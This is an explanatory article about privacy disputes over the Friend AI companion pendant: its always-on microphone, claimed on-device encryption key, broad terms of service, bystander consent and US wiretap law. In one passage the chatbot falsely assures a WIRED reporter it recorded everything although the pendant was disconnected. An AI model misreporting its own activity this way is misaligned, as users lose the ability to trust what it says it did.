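# Privacy criticism of the Friend pendant and Avi Schiffmann's answers

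## What the pendant hears and why Schiffmann wants it always on

Friend is an AI companion made by Avi Schiffmann's start-up and worn as a plastic pendant on a cord. Its microphone is on by default and picks up the wearer and anyone nearby. Critics object to what the company may do with the audio, to the lack of consent from people within range, and to the spread of private surveillance. Schiffmann answers that the product works because it listens constantly, and that its encryption makes it unusually private.

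Schiffmann became known at 17, when he built a website for tracking Covid-19 that tens of millions of people used each day. He left Harvard after one semester and built another site to help Ukrainian refugees find hosts. His first AI device was Tab, a productivity tool in the form of a black disc with a button. He introduced it in October 2023 and pitched it as an AI "life coach", according to Dexerto's *Company reveals wearable AI “Friend” & we spoke to its founder*. Business Insider reported that he once described it as a "wearable mom". Dezeen's *Wearable Friend device aims to fight loneliness with AI companionship* reports that he felt lonely on a business trip to Tokyo with the prototype, found that he wanted company from it more than help, and limited the device to conversation.

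Another company, Based Hardware, sold a different AI necklace that was also called Friend and is now called Omi. Writers often attribute Based Hardware's privacy policy and open-source code to Schiffmann's product, but neither is evidence about his pendant.

### From the microphone to the reply

The first pendant has a microphone and a Bluetooth chip that sends sound to an app on the wearer's iPhone. From there the sound goes over the internet to servers, where a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) writes a reply. When the pendant reached customers in 2025, that model was Google's Gemini, according to Roytburg (2025), in *People destroyed the ‘friend.com’ AI necklace ads with graffiti*. The reply comes back to the phone as a text message because the first pendant has no speaker. The system also stores "memories" of the wearer's life, which the app displays as a graph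 and the system uses in later replies.

The pendant therefore has to send speech through the company's system to an outside firm, the model provider, in order to work. Each exchange also costs money, and Schiffmann told Roytburg, then a reporter at Fortune, that he was paying an "unfathomable amount" whenever people used the pendant.

A wearer can press the light in the middle of the pendant and speak to get a reply, as with a walkie-talkie. The microphone also stays open without a tap or a wake word (a phrase like "Hey Siri" that activates a voice assistant), and the system texts the wearer when something it picks up seems to call for a message. Schiffmann told Roytburg (2024), in *Meet the Harvard dropout who made an AI necklace*, that his own prototype, which he named Emily, would text him unprompted about the traffic he was sitting in. Nearly all of the privacy dispute concerns this always-on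 mode. A press-to-talk pendant would still raise questions about the wearer's data, but it would pick up other people only while the wearer held the button.

By Schiffmann's account, the pendant does not always record. In *How this tiny device became a symbol for the backlash against AI*, he told CNN reporter Clare Duffy that closing the phone app stops the recording. He told Roytburg that if the phone loses its connection to the pendant, "it's not recording", and that the pendant does not store sound to send later. He also claimed that it listens only when the wearer feels its haptics, or small vibrations. This is hard to reconcile with the texts it sends about things that happened when nobody had pressed its light, unless the vibration marks something other than a press. The pendant has no off button. The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I wore Friend, the AI companion that listens all day* found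 it awkward in public and sometimes took it off and put it in a purse.

In 2024, the company's website promised to store no audio or transcripts beyond the "context window", the material a language model can consider at one time. *Friend Wants to Be Your AI Companion* (iClarified, 2024) reports this promise and the company's statement that wearers can delete all memories in the app with one click. Memories are meant to outlast the window so that the companion can ask on Thursday about something from Monday. They are tied to the physical pendant, so a wearer who loses or breaks it loses them too, and the company offers no way to recover them.

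### From pre-order to Friend 2.0

Schiffmann announced the pendant and opened pre-orders on 30 July 2024, as Android Authority (2024) reported that day. It cost $99, worked only with an iPhone, and was to ship to buyers in the United States and Canada in the first quarter of 2025. In January 2025 he postponed shipping to the third quarter. At that stage the pendant ran on Anthropic's Claude model, according to EMARKETER's *Friend delays flagship wearable, shifts focus away from web chatbots*. He also closed the company's web chatbot, saying that chatbots and "embodied companions" did not mix.

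The first pendants went out in summer 2025, at a new price of $129. By the start of October the company had sold about 3,000 and shipped 1,000, for revenue of roughly $348,000. That is $116 each, which fits a mix of early orders at $99 and later ones at $129. According to Gizmodo's *Embattled AI Startup ‘Friend’ Pivots to Website*, an investor update from late September listed only 434 activated pendants, and "activated" meant only that the owner had sent a single message. By November Schiffmann was telling Duffy that around 5,000 had been sold. A million-dollar advertising campaign had by then made the pendant famous, but in 2025 most people were much more likely to see a poster for one than to speak within range of one. The privacy objections are largely about what happens if such devices become common.

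The web chatbot returned that autumn, free to use without a pendant. Schiffmann claimed it had 200,000 users. When someone objected that only typing "Hi" didn't make them a user, he replied that they had created a friend and made a memory, so we can infer little from the figure about how many people came back.

Friend 2.0 followed on 30 July 2026. Wright's *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant* (2026) reports that it replies aloud through a built-in speaker and that each unit has one fixed persona. The owner cannot choose the voice or personality, which the company assigns at random during setup, according to The Gadgeteer's *Friend AI Pendant Gets a Voice, and the Price Jumps to $249* (2026). The price nearly doubled, to $249. Memories now last 30 days unless the owner pays $9.99 a month to keep them, which The Next Web's *Everyone hated Friend’s AI necklace, so it came back* called the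 catch. This seems at odds with a pledge on the company's website never to issue an update meant to erase a companion's identity. Going without the subscription may be better for privacy, though, because a companion that forgets after a month has less information about its owner to draw on.

The new pendant also has "updated models", according to *That AI Wearable You Don't Like Just Got Worse* (Campbell, 2026), but launch coverage disagrees about which company supplies them. WIRED reported that OpenAI does, while The Gadgeteer still described the pendant as running on Gemini. If WIRED is right, the product has had three model providers since the start of 2025, counting the Claude version that never went on general sale. An assurance about how one provider handles the data it receives does not cover the next one.

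### The argument from context

Schiffmann wants the pendant always on so that users don't have to explain their situation first, as they do with a chatbot. In a post from the 2024 launch, which iClarified reproduced, he wrote that always listening means "you don't need to give your friend context". If a user walked out of a meeting and said "that was crazy", the pendant could interpret the remark because it had heard the meeting.

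That August, Schiffmann gave Roytburg a more painful example, in which your girlfriend breaks up with you while you are wearing the pendant. He thought you would pay any amount in that moment to talk to a "friend that was there with you" about what you did wrong.

Schiffmann's breakup example is well chosen, and it supports more than he drew from it. Someone who has just been left can't give a reliable account of the conversation and probably doesn't want to type one out. A press-to-talk button would not help, because the wearer wouldn't know beforehand that the conversation would end in a breakup. If a companion is most useful at moments like that, and no one can predict them, then the microphone has to be on nearly all the time. This takes the argument from "listening is useful" to "listening must be the default", which is reasonable as far as the wearer's own interests go.

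The same reasoning applies to the messages the pendant sends unprompted. Schiffmann told Business Insider that a friend who texts "Good luck on the interview" is more productive than a reminder that a meeting starts in five minutes. The pendant can send that text only if it already knows about the interview, and the less the wearer has to tell it, the more it resembles a friend who remembered.

The pendant also offers company. Schiffmann told Duffy that he likes to wear his to the cinema when he goes alone, so that he can discuss the plot with it afterwards. This has almost no effect on other people's privacy, since most of what the microphone picks up is the film. The breakup is Schiffmann's most persuasive case for always listening, but it involves someone else's private words. To tell the wearer what he did wrong, the system must have picked up what his girlfriend said and sent it to a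 server, although she did not buy a pendant.

### What happened in an actual breakup

In *I tried the viral AI 'Friend' necklace everyone's talking about*, Roytburg (2025) describes wearing a pendant for two weeks in autumn 2025, during which someone broke up with her over the phone. After the call, she found a text remarking that the "vibe" felt intense and another complaining of "so many wild fragments" and asking what she had been trying to say. When she tearfully asked the pendant for advice, it asked her to explain what had happened, which Schiffmann's always-on design was supposed to make unnecessary.

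This is a damaging report on the product. The pendant, which Schiffmann was by then selling for $129, could not handle the same situation he had described to the same reporter a year earlier.

Her experience does much less to weaken the argument itself. Schiffmann claimed that a companion would need no briefing if it had taken in the breakup, and hers had not. The reason may be that this was a phone call, and unless she had it on speaker, the microphone could have picked up only her half. She also describes herself as "a famous mutterer". In the scene Schiffmann had imagined, the couple are presumably in the same room. This was one call with one first-generation pendant, so someone who believes in the idea can fairly call the result an engineering problem. Schiffmann more or less did, disputing none of her complaints and answering nearly all of them with "We're working on it."

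The case bears on privacy because the wearer accepts an open microphone in return for being understood without explanation, and during that call the microphone was open but the wearer was not understood. The pendant's poor hearing is also little comfort to the people around the wearer, since a system that catches half a conversation can still store a memory of it, possibly a wrong one.

Roytburg's other experiences during the two weeks suggest that the breakup was not a one-off. She often had to put her lips to the pendant and repeat herself two or three times. Answers usually took seven to ten seconds, and sometimes none came or the connection dropped. The system could not tell background talk from speech meant for it. After she chatted with a friend about the friend's job, it sent a text asking how Roytburg coped with "this manager and VP". It also lost her name after about a week and a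 half.

The pendant did have some successes. At a comedy show it remarked on the comic's "good crowdwork", and when she hurried from one meeting to another it wished her luck with the quick turnaround. These were small successes, but the pendant responded without being told where she was, as Schiffmann had promised.

Other praise for the pendant concerns its memory. Duffy found it notable that, days after she told the pendant she had interviewed Schiffmann, it asked how her report was going. Remembering what the wearer deliberately tells it is useful, but a companion with a press-to-talk button could do that just as well. Roytburg's pendant immediately identified "that Irish guy" as a man who had harassed her in a bar, but her account doesn't make clear whether it had picked up the incident or she had described it afterwards. Only the remarks about the comic and the meetings clearly support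 leaving the microphone on.

Tom's Guide was kinder after a week's wear. Its reviewer felt "more noticed" thanks to well-timed check-ins and thought the pendant might comfort someone lonely or homesick, even though it sometimes misread the moment entirely. So some of the comfort seems not to depend on the pendant hearing well. Schiffmann had allowed for this in 2024, when Roytburg asked him whether Emily's answers got repetitive. He said that what mattered most was having something to talk at that would "kind of vaguely say something relevant". This is a believable account of why people like the pendant, but it conflicts with the argument that the pendant must always listen for context. A companion that listened only at the press of a button could give vaguely relevant answers without a record of the whole day, and so, presumably, could the web chatbot that his company brought back in autumn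 2025, which works without the pendant's microphone.

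## Who can read what the pendant records

Schiffmann tells people worried about the open microphone that almost nobody can access what it picks up. He told Duffy in *Trying out Friend, the Viral AI Necklace* (2025), a CNN podcast, that the pendant is "kind of the most private way to talk to AI right now". The claim has a real design idea behind it, though it is surprising for a device that sends speech to servers all day.

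### The key in the pendant

Schiffmann described the pendant to Roytburg as "a living YubiKey". A YubiKey is a small piece of hardware that people plug into a computer or hold against a phone to log in to an account. It contains a secret that never leaves the device, so a thief who has the password still can't get in without it. By Schiffmann's account, each pendant contains an encryption key, and without the pendant the wearer's data is "completely inaccessible". He said that if he smashed a wearer's pendant with a hammer, the data would be gone forever. He also said that a journalist's husband had done this to her pendant, and that her memories were lost with it.

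Schiffmann's claim goes further than the comparison suggests. A YubiKey normally controls who can log in, but the service can still read whatever it stores. Schiffmann says that his own company can't read the data either, because he has neither your pendant nor the "password" inside it. Destroying the only key makes every encrypted copy useless at once, including forgotten backups, which security engineers call crypto-shredding. For a device that records this much, that would be better than an ordinary delete button, because the wearer can do it alone, without trusting the company to carry out a deletion request.

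It works only if the pendant holds the sole copy of the key and nobody has kept a readable copy of the data elsewhere.

Schiffmann also has a selfish reason to build it this way, which makes his account more believable. He told Duffy that he did not want a subpoena because somebody had "chopped someone's head off" while wearing a Friend. A company that can't read its customers' data has little to hand over. The messaging app Signal has answered subpoenas with little more than the dates an account was created and last connected. Schiffmann said that encryption had taken priority over many product features, which is plausible given how poorly the pendant performed for Roytburg.

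Accounts of where the data is stored differ, however. MacRumors' *New 'Friend' Necklace Offers AI Companionship* (2024) reported that the necklace itself stored the memories and that nothing went to cloud servers. Dezeen's *Friend AI necklace* reported that all recorded data went to the cloud for processing. Schiffmann's later comments fit Dezeen's version. He first told Duffy that the data was not uploaded to a cloud, then corrected himself, saying that it was "in a sense", but "encrypted through the device". So the hammer destroys a key, and the encrypted data may stay on a server indefinitely. "Gone forever" means that nobody can read the data, which is good enough if the encryption is sound.

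### A colleague's sentence

Suppose someone wearing the first pendant has lunch with a colleague, Dana, who mentions a job interview at another firm on Thursday. The table shows how Dana's remark moves through the system. Entries with an asterisk are inferred from how cloud language models work, and the others come from Schiffmann's account or from what the pendant visibly does.

| Where the remark is | Who could read it | What a hammer would do to it |
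|---|---|---|
| In the pendant, as sound | Nobody, if the pendant keeps no recording, as Schiffmann says | Nothing, once the sound has left the pendant |
| On the wearer's phone, on its way to the servers | The Friend app* | Nothing* |
| On the company's servers, which prepare it for the model | The company, if its software keeps a log or an employee looks* | Nothing, if a log exists* |
| At Google, the model provider | Google's systems, and possibly its staff* | Nothing* |
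| In a text to the wearer about Dana's interview | The wearer and anyone who sees the phone | Nothing to a screenshot; the app's own message history may or may not survive* |
| In a stored memory that Dana is looking for a new job | Nobody without the pendant, according to Schiffmann | Make it permanently unreadable |

Smashing the pendant with a hammer affects only the memories in the last row. This is useful because memories accumulate, and a year of them would tell a thief or an investigator far more than one remark in transit. But by the time a memory exists, Dana's words have already been readable on two companies' computers, and destroying the pendant doesn't undo that.

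The memory also becomes readable again whenever the system uses it. For the companion to wish Dana luck on Thursday, the system has to decrypt the memory and send it to the language model along with whatever the microphone has just picked up. Schiffmann told neither Roytburg nor Duffy where the decryption happens. It could be on the phone or on a server, but the memory has to reach the model as plain text. The claim that nobody else can read the data is therefore strongest when the pendant is disconnected or broken, and weaker while someone is wearing it and talking, because the key is then in use.

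The model provider's contract with Friend determines how long the provider keeps its copy. In 2025, Google's standard terms for developers let it keep prompts and replies from the Gemini service for 55 days to check for abuse. OpenAI's standard terms allowed up to 30 days, and some customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Neither Roytburg nor Duffy reports what Friend had arranged. On Google's standard terms, Dana's remark could stay on Google's systems for nearly eight weeks, even if the wearer smashed the pendant straight after lunch.

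### End-to-end encryption with a model at one end

At the 2024 launch, the company said that it encrypted data end to end. In a messaging app, this means that messages can be read only on the phones of the people talking, and not by the company that passes them along. With a companion like Friend, the user is talking to a language model, which can't produce a useful reply from encrypted text. The model therefore has to be one of the ends, and it runs on an outside firm's computers.

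The end-to-end claim can still be literally true if Google counts as an end, but most people would take it to mean that no company can read the conversation. If the pendant's maker meant only that it encrypts data whenever the data is sent, that is useful, but any online bank does the same. Notebookcheck's *'Friend' launches as creepy AI gadget* (2024) repeated the claim but noted that the privacy policy was "not yet very detailed", although the company was already taking orders.

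A cloud companion could come closer to the usual meaning if its servers decrypted data only inside sealed hardware that their operator cannot inspect, as Apple's do for some of its AI features. A small enough model could also run on the phone. Schiffmann did not mention either approach to Roytburg or Duffy. His remark to Roytburg about Google's API, which is the ordinary way for developers to send text to a model, suggests that the first pendant used neither.

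The launch promise about storage has a similar gap. Dezeen summarised it as no long-term storage of audio or transcripts. The Teenager Today's *A Friend Around Your Neck* kept the qualifier that the company stores nothing past the context window, which is limited by the amount of text rather than by time. Anthropic's Claude, the model at launch, could take in roughly 150,000 words, and Google's main Gemini models in 2025 could take in about 750,000. If the microphone picks up 30,000 words on a talkative day, Claude's window holds five days of conversation and Gemini's holds twenty-five. The company probably used much less, since it pays for every word it sends. Even so, the promised limit became about five times looser when the company changed its model provider, although the wording stayed the same.

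The promise also never covered memories. A note that Dana is looking for a new job is neither audio nor a transcript, but it contains the part of the conversation that Dana would most want to keep private.

### If a court asks

Schiffmann's subpoena argument is sound for his company. If it holds only encrypted memories and no key, a court could order it to hand them over but would learn nothing from them. Wearers have less protection. If the key is in the pendant, anyone who has the pendant has the key, and someone under arrest may well be wearing it. Police could also look for the companion's texts on the wearer's phone, or ask the model provider for any data it still has. A wearer who smashes the pendant after learning of an investigation might be committing a crime by destroying evidence.

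So the design protects Schiffmann from being drawn into a criminal case more than it protects the wearer's conversations. He was candid about this with Duffy, saying he did not want to be responsible.

### What the terms allow

The company's legal documents let it do much more with wearers' data than Schiffmann's description suggests. Roytburg reported in October 2025 that they contained clauses on "biometric data consent", under which the company may passively record audio and video, collect facial and voice data, and use all of it to train AI. They also allow the company to use data for research and personalization. Wearers give up jury trials, class actions and court proceedings, and must take any dispute to arbitration in San Francisco. In her review of the pendant, Roytburg contrasted its marketing as a friend with a sign-up process that she said reads more like a "surveillance waiver".

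Schiffmann did not deny any of it. He told her that Friend was a weird, first-of-its-kind product and that the terms were deliberately "a bit extreme" so that he would not have to keep editing them, since he had a team of three and lawyers were expensive. He said neither Google nor Friend was using wearers' data to build models, and that the training clause was there "so we're covered, but we're not doing it yet". He also said he did not plan to sell the data, or to train his own or anyone else's models on it.

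Some of this is convincing. The first pendant has no camera, so the clause about video and faces lets the company collect data that its product can't record. A cautious lawyer might well write a clause that broadly so the client wouldn't have to pay for a revision later.

The voice clause is harder to dismiss as boilerplate because, according to Roytburg, Schiffmann said the pendant listens constantly to work out who said what. He told her that it was technically "not recording stuff" and that the listening was "for an AI, not for a human". A system can separate the voices in one conversation without knowing whose they are. But to recognise Dana on Thursday as the person from Monday's lunch, it would have to rely on context or store a measurement of Dana's voice, and such a measurement is biometric data of the kind the clause covers. It is unclear whether the pendant stores these measurements.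 Roytburg's pendant could not tell her own questions from other people's chatter, so it may not have been doing much to identify speakers at all.

The more important difference is between what a company does with its customers' data now and what they have already allowed it to do. "We don't train on your data" describes a current practice, which the company can change at any time and outsiders would have trouble noticing. The permission customers gave in the terms lasts until someone rewrites them. It matters if the company's practice changes, and it matters more if the company is sold.

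Friend could plausibly be sold, since Schiffmann told Roytburg that he did not have much money left. At a protest against the pendant in New York's Washington Square Park, he signed a makeshift contract promising not to sell Friend to a big technology company that could use it to gather more personal data. He told Duffy that he had received no such offers and would refuse them. He may well mean it, but if the company failed, its creditors and investors would have a say in what happened to its assets, and the contract would probably not prevent a sale. The pledge also does not affect Google's access as a supplier, through which it was already receiving wearers' conversations.

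Here the encryption would help, if it works as Schiffmann says. A buyer would get a store of memories that it could not open, and Friend could not train a model on them either. The permission to train would then be useful only for conversations that the company copied while they passed through its servers in readable form. Those are the only conversations that smashing the pendant with a hammer would not protect, and for them wearers have only Schiffmann's word. If he has no plans to train on the data and can't read most of it, he would lose very little by promising to ask wearers first.

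Under the arbitration clause, if the company did start training on conversations, each wearer who objected would have to bring a separate case. The harm to one person from a misused transcript is hard to price, and few people would travel to San Francisco over it or hire a lawyer who would. Class actions exist largely for losses like this. Schiffmann expects to be sued one day and told Roytburg that it would be "really cool to see", but his terms make it much less likely that a wearer will sue in court.

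### Where there is no pendant to smash

Schiffmann's defence rests on a key in the pendant, so it does not apply to the web chatbot, which has no hardware. By late 2025 he claimed 200,000 chatbot users and about 5,000 pendants sold. On those figures, which use a loose definition of "user", the key protects roughly one Friend customer in forty.

Chatbot users choose what to type and don't send in a colleague's voice by accident, which removes much of the problem with bystanders but doesn't limit who can read the conversation. If a user can log in from a new computer and find that the companion remembers everything, then anyone with the password can read those memories, and the company can presumably read them on its servers too. The hammer line doesn't describe accounts created on the website.

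Friend 2.0 also includes a pendant, but Schiffmann was talking about the first version when he described the key to Roytburg and Duffy. His assurance that "Google's not doing that" also doesn't apply if OpenAI now supplies the model, as some launch coverage reports. OpenAI's standard terms have likewise ruled out training on developers' data unless they opt in, so the practical difference may be small. However, the broad permission in Friend's own terms would also cover a less careful supplier.

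The 30-day limit on unpaid memories need not conflict with the encryption, because a server can delete a file on schedule without being able to read it. A wearer would want to know whether the company actually deletes the memories or only withholds them. If an owner who starts paying in the third month gets the first month's memories back, the company had kept them. If they are permanently deleted, the free version has a deletion schedule that many privacy advocates would welcome in other products.

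The Next Web writes that the privacy objections to Friend have not changed and have only "got louder". In one respect they have grown, because the companion now speaks. The first pendant sent its remark about Dana's interview to the wearer's phone, whereas Friend 2.0 could say it aloud in front of Dana's manager. Encryption can't prevent this, because the pendant would be working as intended.

### The $30,000 test

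Schiffmann told Duffy in November 2025 that he had just paid $30,000 for professional hackers to try to break into the company's system. That is a large sum for a start-up with a handful of staff and little cash, which suggests that he was not treating security as mere publicity. In the interview he did not say who the hackers were, what they had access to or what they found. The test also came before Friend 2.0.

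AI CERTs writes that Friend has released no independent security audit, while established platforms usually publish summaries of theirs. AI CERTs sells certifications, so it has an interest in the matter.

The hammer defence depends on what the company itself can see. Publishing the hackers' report would do little to settle that, because such a test normally checks whether a stranger can break in, and a failed break-in is not evidence about the company's own access. The smashed pendant is also weak evidence. The owner loses access to the memories whether the pendant held the only key or the company has a spare and the app has simply stopped showing them. An auditor would need to find out where the key is made and whether a copy ever leaves the pendant, check the servers for logs of readable text, and read the contract with the model provider.

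## People nearby who never agreed

If the encryption works as Schiffmann describes, it keeps a wearer's memories away from thieves, investigators and his own company. It does much less to protect Dana, the colleague who mentioned a job interview over lunch. Dana did not buy the pendant or accept its terms, and may not know that it is a microphone. Dana also has no account in which to see, correct or delete what the system kept. Only the wearer can delete the data or destroy the pendant.

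The wearer may be the person a bystander most wants protection from. In Schiffmann's breakup scene, the girlfriend has just left the man whose pendant holds the encryption key to what she said. Encryption keeps strangers from accessing her words, but he can go over them with his companion as often as he likes.

A defender of the pendant could argue that people have always repeated what others tell them, which is a fair answer for anything the wearer deliberately says to the pendant but fits the open microphone less well. Nobody would call it surveillance if Dana's colleague told a flatmate about the interview, but the flatmate would get a summary from someone Dana chose to confide in. The pendant sends two companies Dana's own words, possibly including some the colleague wasn't paying attention to. Dana could judge how discreet the colleague was, but didn't know there was another listener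 to consider.

### How people reacted

Two WIRED reporters, Kylie Robison and Boone Ashworth, each wore a pendant for about two weeks in 2025 and wrote about it in *I Hate My Friend*. As a journalist, Robison found almost nowhere she could use hers. Tangermann recounts in *New AI Necklace Listens Constantly and Uses All That Data to Complain* that someone at a party in San Francisco accused her of "wearing a wire". She concluded that the pendant was taboo "even at the most tech-minded gatherings", and from then on wore it only at home and in the office.

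Robison's experience shows that some people object strongly once they know what the pendant is, but not how many. She said she was not the target customer. The other party guests also had more reason to be suspicious of a reporter wearing a microphone than of someone in another job. In Tangermann's retelling, Ashworth's troubles were mostly with the connection and the chatbot's insults. But one of those insults is relevant to bystanders, because it followed a rant about the pendant that Ashworth had addressed to a human friend.

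Roytburg met more curiosity than hostility in New York. She wore her pendant on the subway, at work, in the grocery store and at comedy shows, and three strangers stopped her to ask about it and what she thought of it. The advertisements had made it recognisable. But strangers who stop briefly have less privacy at stake than a party guest who may talk near the pendant for an hour.

The people with more at stake were those whose conversations turned up in Roytburg's texts, including her manager and the friend who had been talking about work. During a meeting with the manager, the pendant's system sent Roytburg a text that began "Whoa, your manager approves me?" Roytburg doesn't say in her review whether either of them knew the microphone was on.

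Duffy felt uncomfortable wearing the pendant in public around people who had not agreed to an AI device listening to them. Bystanders rely mainly on the wearer's conscience for protection, and other wearers may not think about consent at all.

### Bad hearing

The first pendant often missed what its own wearer said, so it presumably missed much of what other people said too. This gives people at the next table some protection, because they lose little privacy if their words never become intelligible text, whatever the company's terms allow.

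The fragments that do get through can be worse than a full record. If Dana says, "I'd never leave for that job," and the microphone catches only the end, the system could store a memory that Dana plans to leave, and the companion could later bring it up with the wearer. Dana can't correct the memory because Dana doesn't know it exists. The text about the manager who "approves me" looks like a harmless case of this, since the system seems to have treated a remark in a work meeting as being about the chatbot.

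Both ways of reducing these errors have a drawback for bystanders. Better microphones would also capture more of everyone's conversation. Better speaker attribution, which Schiffmann gives as the reason for the constant listening, should stop the system from confusing Dana with the wearer, but it does so by marking which words were Dana's.

### Can anyone tell when it is listening?

Schiffmann says the wearer can tell from the app and the haptics whether the pendant is listening. If closing the app stops the microphone, as he says, a considerate wearer can close it before a private conversation, but has to remember to.

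Charlotte Vautier, a French journalist who got a pendant from the United States, could not work out whether it was still listening after she closed the app. She told AFP, for *Data fears and tech resentment greet AI wearable's Europe launch*, that the pendant can't be switched off and that its indicator light stays on. The Tom's Guide reviewer took the constant light to mean that the pendant was always listening.

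These accounts don't prove Schiffmann wrong. The light may show only that the pendant has power, in which case it would stay on after the microphone had stopped sending anything. But then a bystander couldn't tell from the light whether the microphone was sending. The other signs don't help a bystander either, because the app is on the wearer's phone and only the wearer can feel the vibration.

Wearers themselves can't easily check afterwards what their pendants heard. WIRED's reporters found no log, and asking the chatbot doesn't help much. Ashworth took his pendant out with an old iPhone that had no mobile data. According to Tangermann, the chatbot assured him that it had recorded everything he said on the outing, although the pendant had been unable to connect. A language model can answer confidently about its own microphone without any access to the microphone's status, so a wearer also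 has no reason to trust it when it says it wasn't listening.

Many people don't recognise the pendant. Tom's Guide reports that people constantly asked about it, and that some took it for a fashion statement and others for a microphone or health device. Roytburg compared it to a Life Alert button, the kind older people press to call for help after a fall. Friend 2.0 may be easier to notice because it answers aloud, but by then it has already picked up the conversation.

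Limitless, the maker of a rival pendant for remembering conversations, gave its device a clearer signal, a white light that is on while it records. In the company's help page *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording*, Liou tells wearers to keep the light facing outwards so that people can see it. Liou's guide for bystanders, *Talking to Someone Wearing the Pendant*, also published by the company, says that they can ask the wearer to turn the device off. Bystanders still have to know that the white light means the device is recording.

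### Who has to ask

Friend leaves it to wearers to ask others for permission. Its privacy policy, as Duffy told her listeners, makes wearers agree to obey local privacy and recording laws and says the company is not liable if they break them. She added that it was probably a good idea to let the people around you know. Vautier told AFP that during set-up, users tick several boxes agreeing to record the people around them "without even asking them".

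Making the wearer responsible makes some sense, because the wearer, unlike the company, knows who is in the room and can speak to them. Limitless's terms also required its customers to notify people and get their consent before recording. That rule is hard to enforce, but customers can understand what it requires. "Obey the law" is much less useful to someone who doesn't know the law, and in many American states the law doesn't require asking anyone.

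The pendant's design also makes Friend's policy hard to follow. A wearer can ask permission before pressing a button, but the pendant listens all the time so that it can pick up conversations nobody expected. To ask everyone first at a restaurant, the wearer would have to announce the pendant when joining a table, when someone else sat down, and when the waiter came.

Schiffmann gave no direct answer about people who never agreed to be heard in his interviews with Roytburg, Duffy or AFP, and none was found elsewhere. Duffy came close to asking for one when she asked what he had done to keep "people's private conversations" private. He talked about subpoenas, encryption and the hackers he had hired, which all concern outsiders getting at the data, while the bystander's complaint is that the pendant collected it.

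Schiffmann told Roytburg that the listening is "for an AI, not for a human." This could partly answer the concern about bystanders, since most people would rather have software process their conversation than have a stranger read it. But the software sends the results to the wearer, whom the bystander often knows.

### Two conversations in a café

Whether a recording is legal in the United States depends mainly on who has consented. The federal wiretap law requires only one participant's consent, so anyone in a conversation may record it, or let someone else do so, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong such as blackmail or fraud. Most states, including New York, have a similar rule.

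California is one of roughly a dozen states that require everyone's consent to being recorded in at least some situations. Section 632 of its Penal Code makes it a crime to use an "electronic amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop on or record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. A first offence can bring a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, up to a year in jail, or both. The person recorded can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damage, whichever is greater.

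Suppose Dana and the wearer are having coffee in New York. The one-party rule generally allows the pendant to listen, even if Dana doesn't know about it, because the wearer is part of the conversation and has agreed. Makers of AI notetakers rely on the same rule. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* discusses a suit against Granola, whose notetaker can allegedly record meetings without notifying the participants. The law firm considers one-party consent a "significant hurdle" for the federal claim because the person using the notetaker has agreed.

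In San Francisco, Dana's consent matters too if the conversation is confidential. The statute excludes conversations that participants may reasonably expect to be overheard or recorded. Dana would have a decent claim after describing the interview quietly at a corner table, but a poor one after shouting about it across the counter. If the wearer had said that the pendant was listening and Dana had kept talking, the claim would be very weak. Telling people about the pendant would therefore remove most of the wearer's legal risk, though what happened at Robison's party shows why a wearer might not want to.

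Suppose the pendant picks up two strangers discussing a divorce at the next table. The wearer is not part of their conversation and neither stranger has agreed, so one-party consent no longer protects the wearer, even in New York. But federal law protects spoken words only if the speakers expect that nobody is intercepting them and the circumstances justify that expectation. People talking at normal volume within a metre of a stranger will struggle to show this. They face much the same problem in California, where the law excludes conversations that others may overhear.

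Bystanders have a stronger case if the microphone picks up something that a person in the wearer's seat could not have heard. That seems unlikely with the first pendant, since Roytburg had to put her lips to hers to be heard. A more sensitive microphone would improve the companion but also weaken the wearer's legal position.

Both laws also cover only intentional acts, and the wearer may not have noticed the strangers at all. California's Supreme Court held in 1969 that switching on a recorder that happens to catch a private conversation does not meet this requirement. But in *Rojas v. HSBC* (2018), a California appeal court revived a suit by a woman whose personal calls to her daughter were recorded by the bank where the daughter worked, which recorded its employees' calls all the time. Someone who records everything may know that the recordings will include private conversations. An always-on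 pendant looks more like the bank's system than like a tape recorder switched on once.

### Does passing sound through count as recording?

Schiffmann's claim that the pendant technically isn't recording probably makes no difference under federal law. The wiretap law defines interception as using a device to acquire the contents of a communication, which can happen without anyone keeping a copy.

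California's wording leaves more room for argument. It covers eavesdropping as well as recording, but only with a device that amplifies or records. Lawyers could dispute whether that describes a microphone that streams speech to a server, which turns it into a reply and discards the sound, and whether a stored memory of a conversation is a record of it. According to Tom's Guide, the app says that it deletes recordings after processing, which doesn't help Friend's case because it implies that the system makes them.

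No court is known to have decided these questions for an always-on companion. The nearest cases involve phone calls. Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, describes a suit alleging that Google's software broke California's wiretapping law by analysing live calls to Home Depot. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that in August 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant had handled a customer's call to Domino's. The customer sued for both wiretapping and recording. The ruling means only that her allegations would be enough if she could prove them, and it concerned a phone call rather than a conversation in a place like a café. Still, a company can't assume that a judge will dismiss such a case because the listener was software.

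### Lawsuits

No lawsuit against Friend over the pendant's listening was found as of early December 2026, although Schiffmann expects that the company will "probably be sued" one day. The lack of a suit is weak evidence that the pendant is lawful, because few people own one and the people it overhears may never find out.

Bystanders have started to sue the makers of more common products. Justin Brewer had no account with Otter.ai, a transcription company, but joined a Zoom meeting in which its notetaker was running. Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent* reports his claim that the company recorded calls without everyone's consent and trained its AI on the recordings. The consolidated case also involves Illinois's biometric privacy law, which requires a company to get a person's written release before collecting a voiceprint. If Friend's system stores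 voiceprints, which is unclear, a wearer could not give that release for Dana by ticking a box. ZwillGen's *First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) says that the theories in the case could extend to other consumer products, and that at the end of July 2026 the court had not yet heard argument on Otter's motion to dismiss.

A suit over Meta's AI glasses is closer to Friend's situation because people also wear the glasses among strangers. Customers sued in March 2026 after Swedish newspapers reported that contractors in Kenya had reviewed intimate footage from the glasses. *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Dupré, 2026) reports that on 1 September the customers' lawyers added a class of bystanders, who say they had no opportunity to consent. *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*, an article by lawyers in Law360, says the case raises the question of whether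 privacy law and product disclosures adequately address the risks to nonusers.

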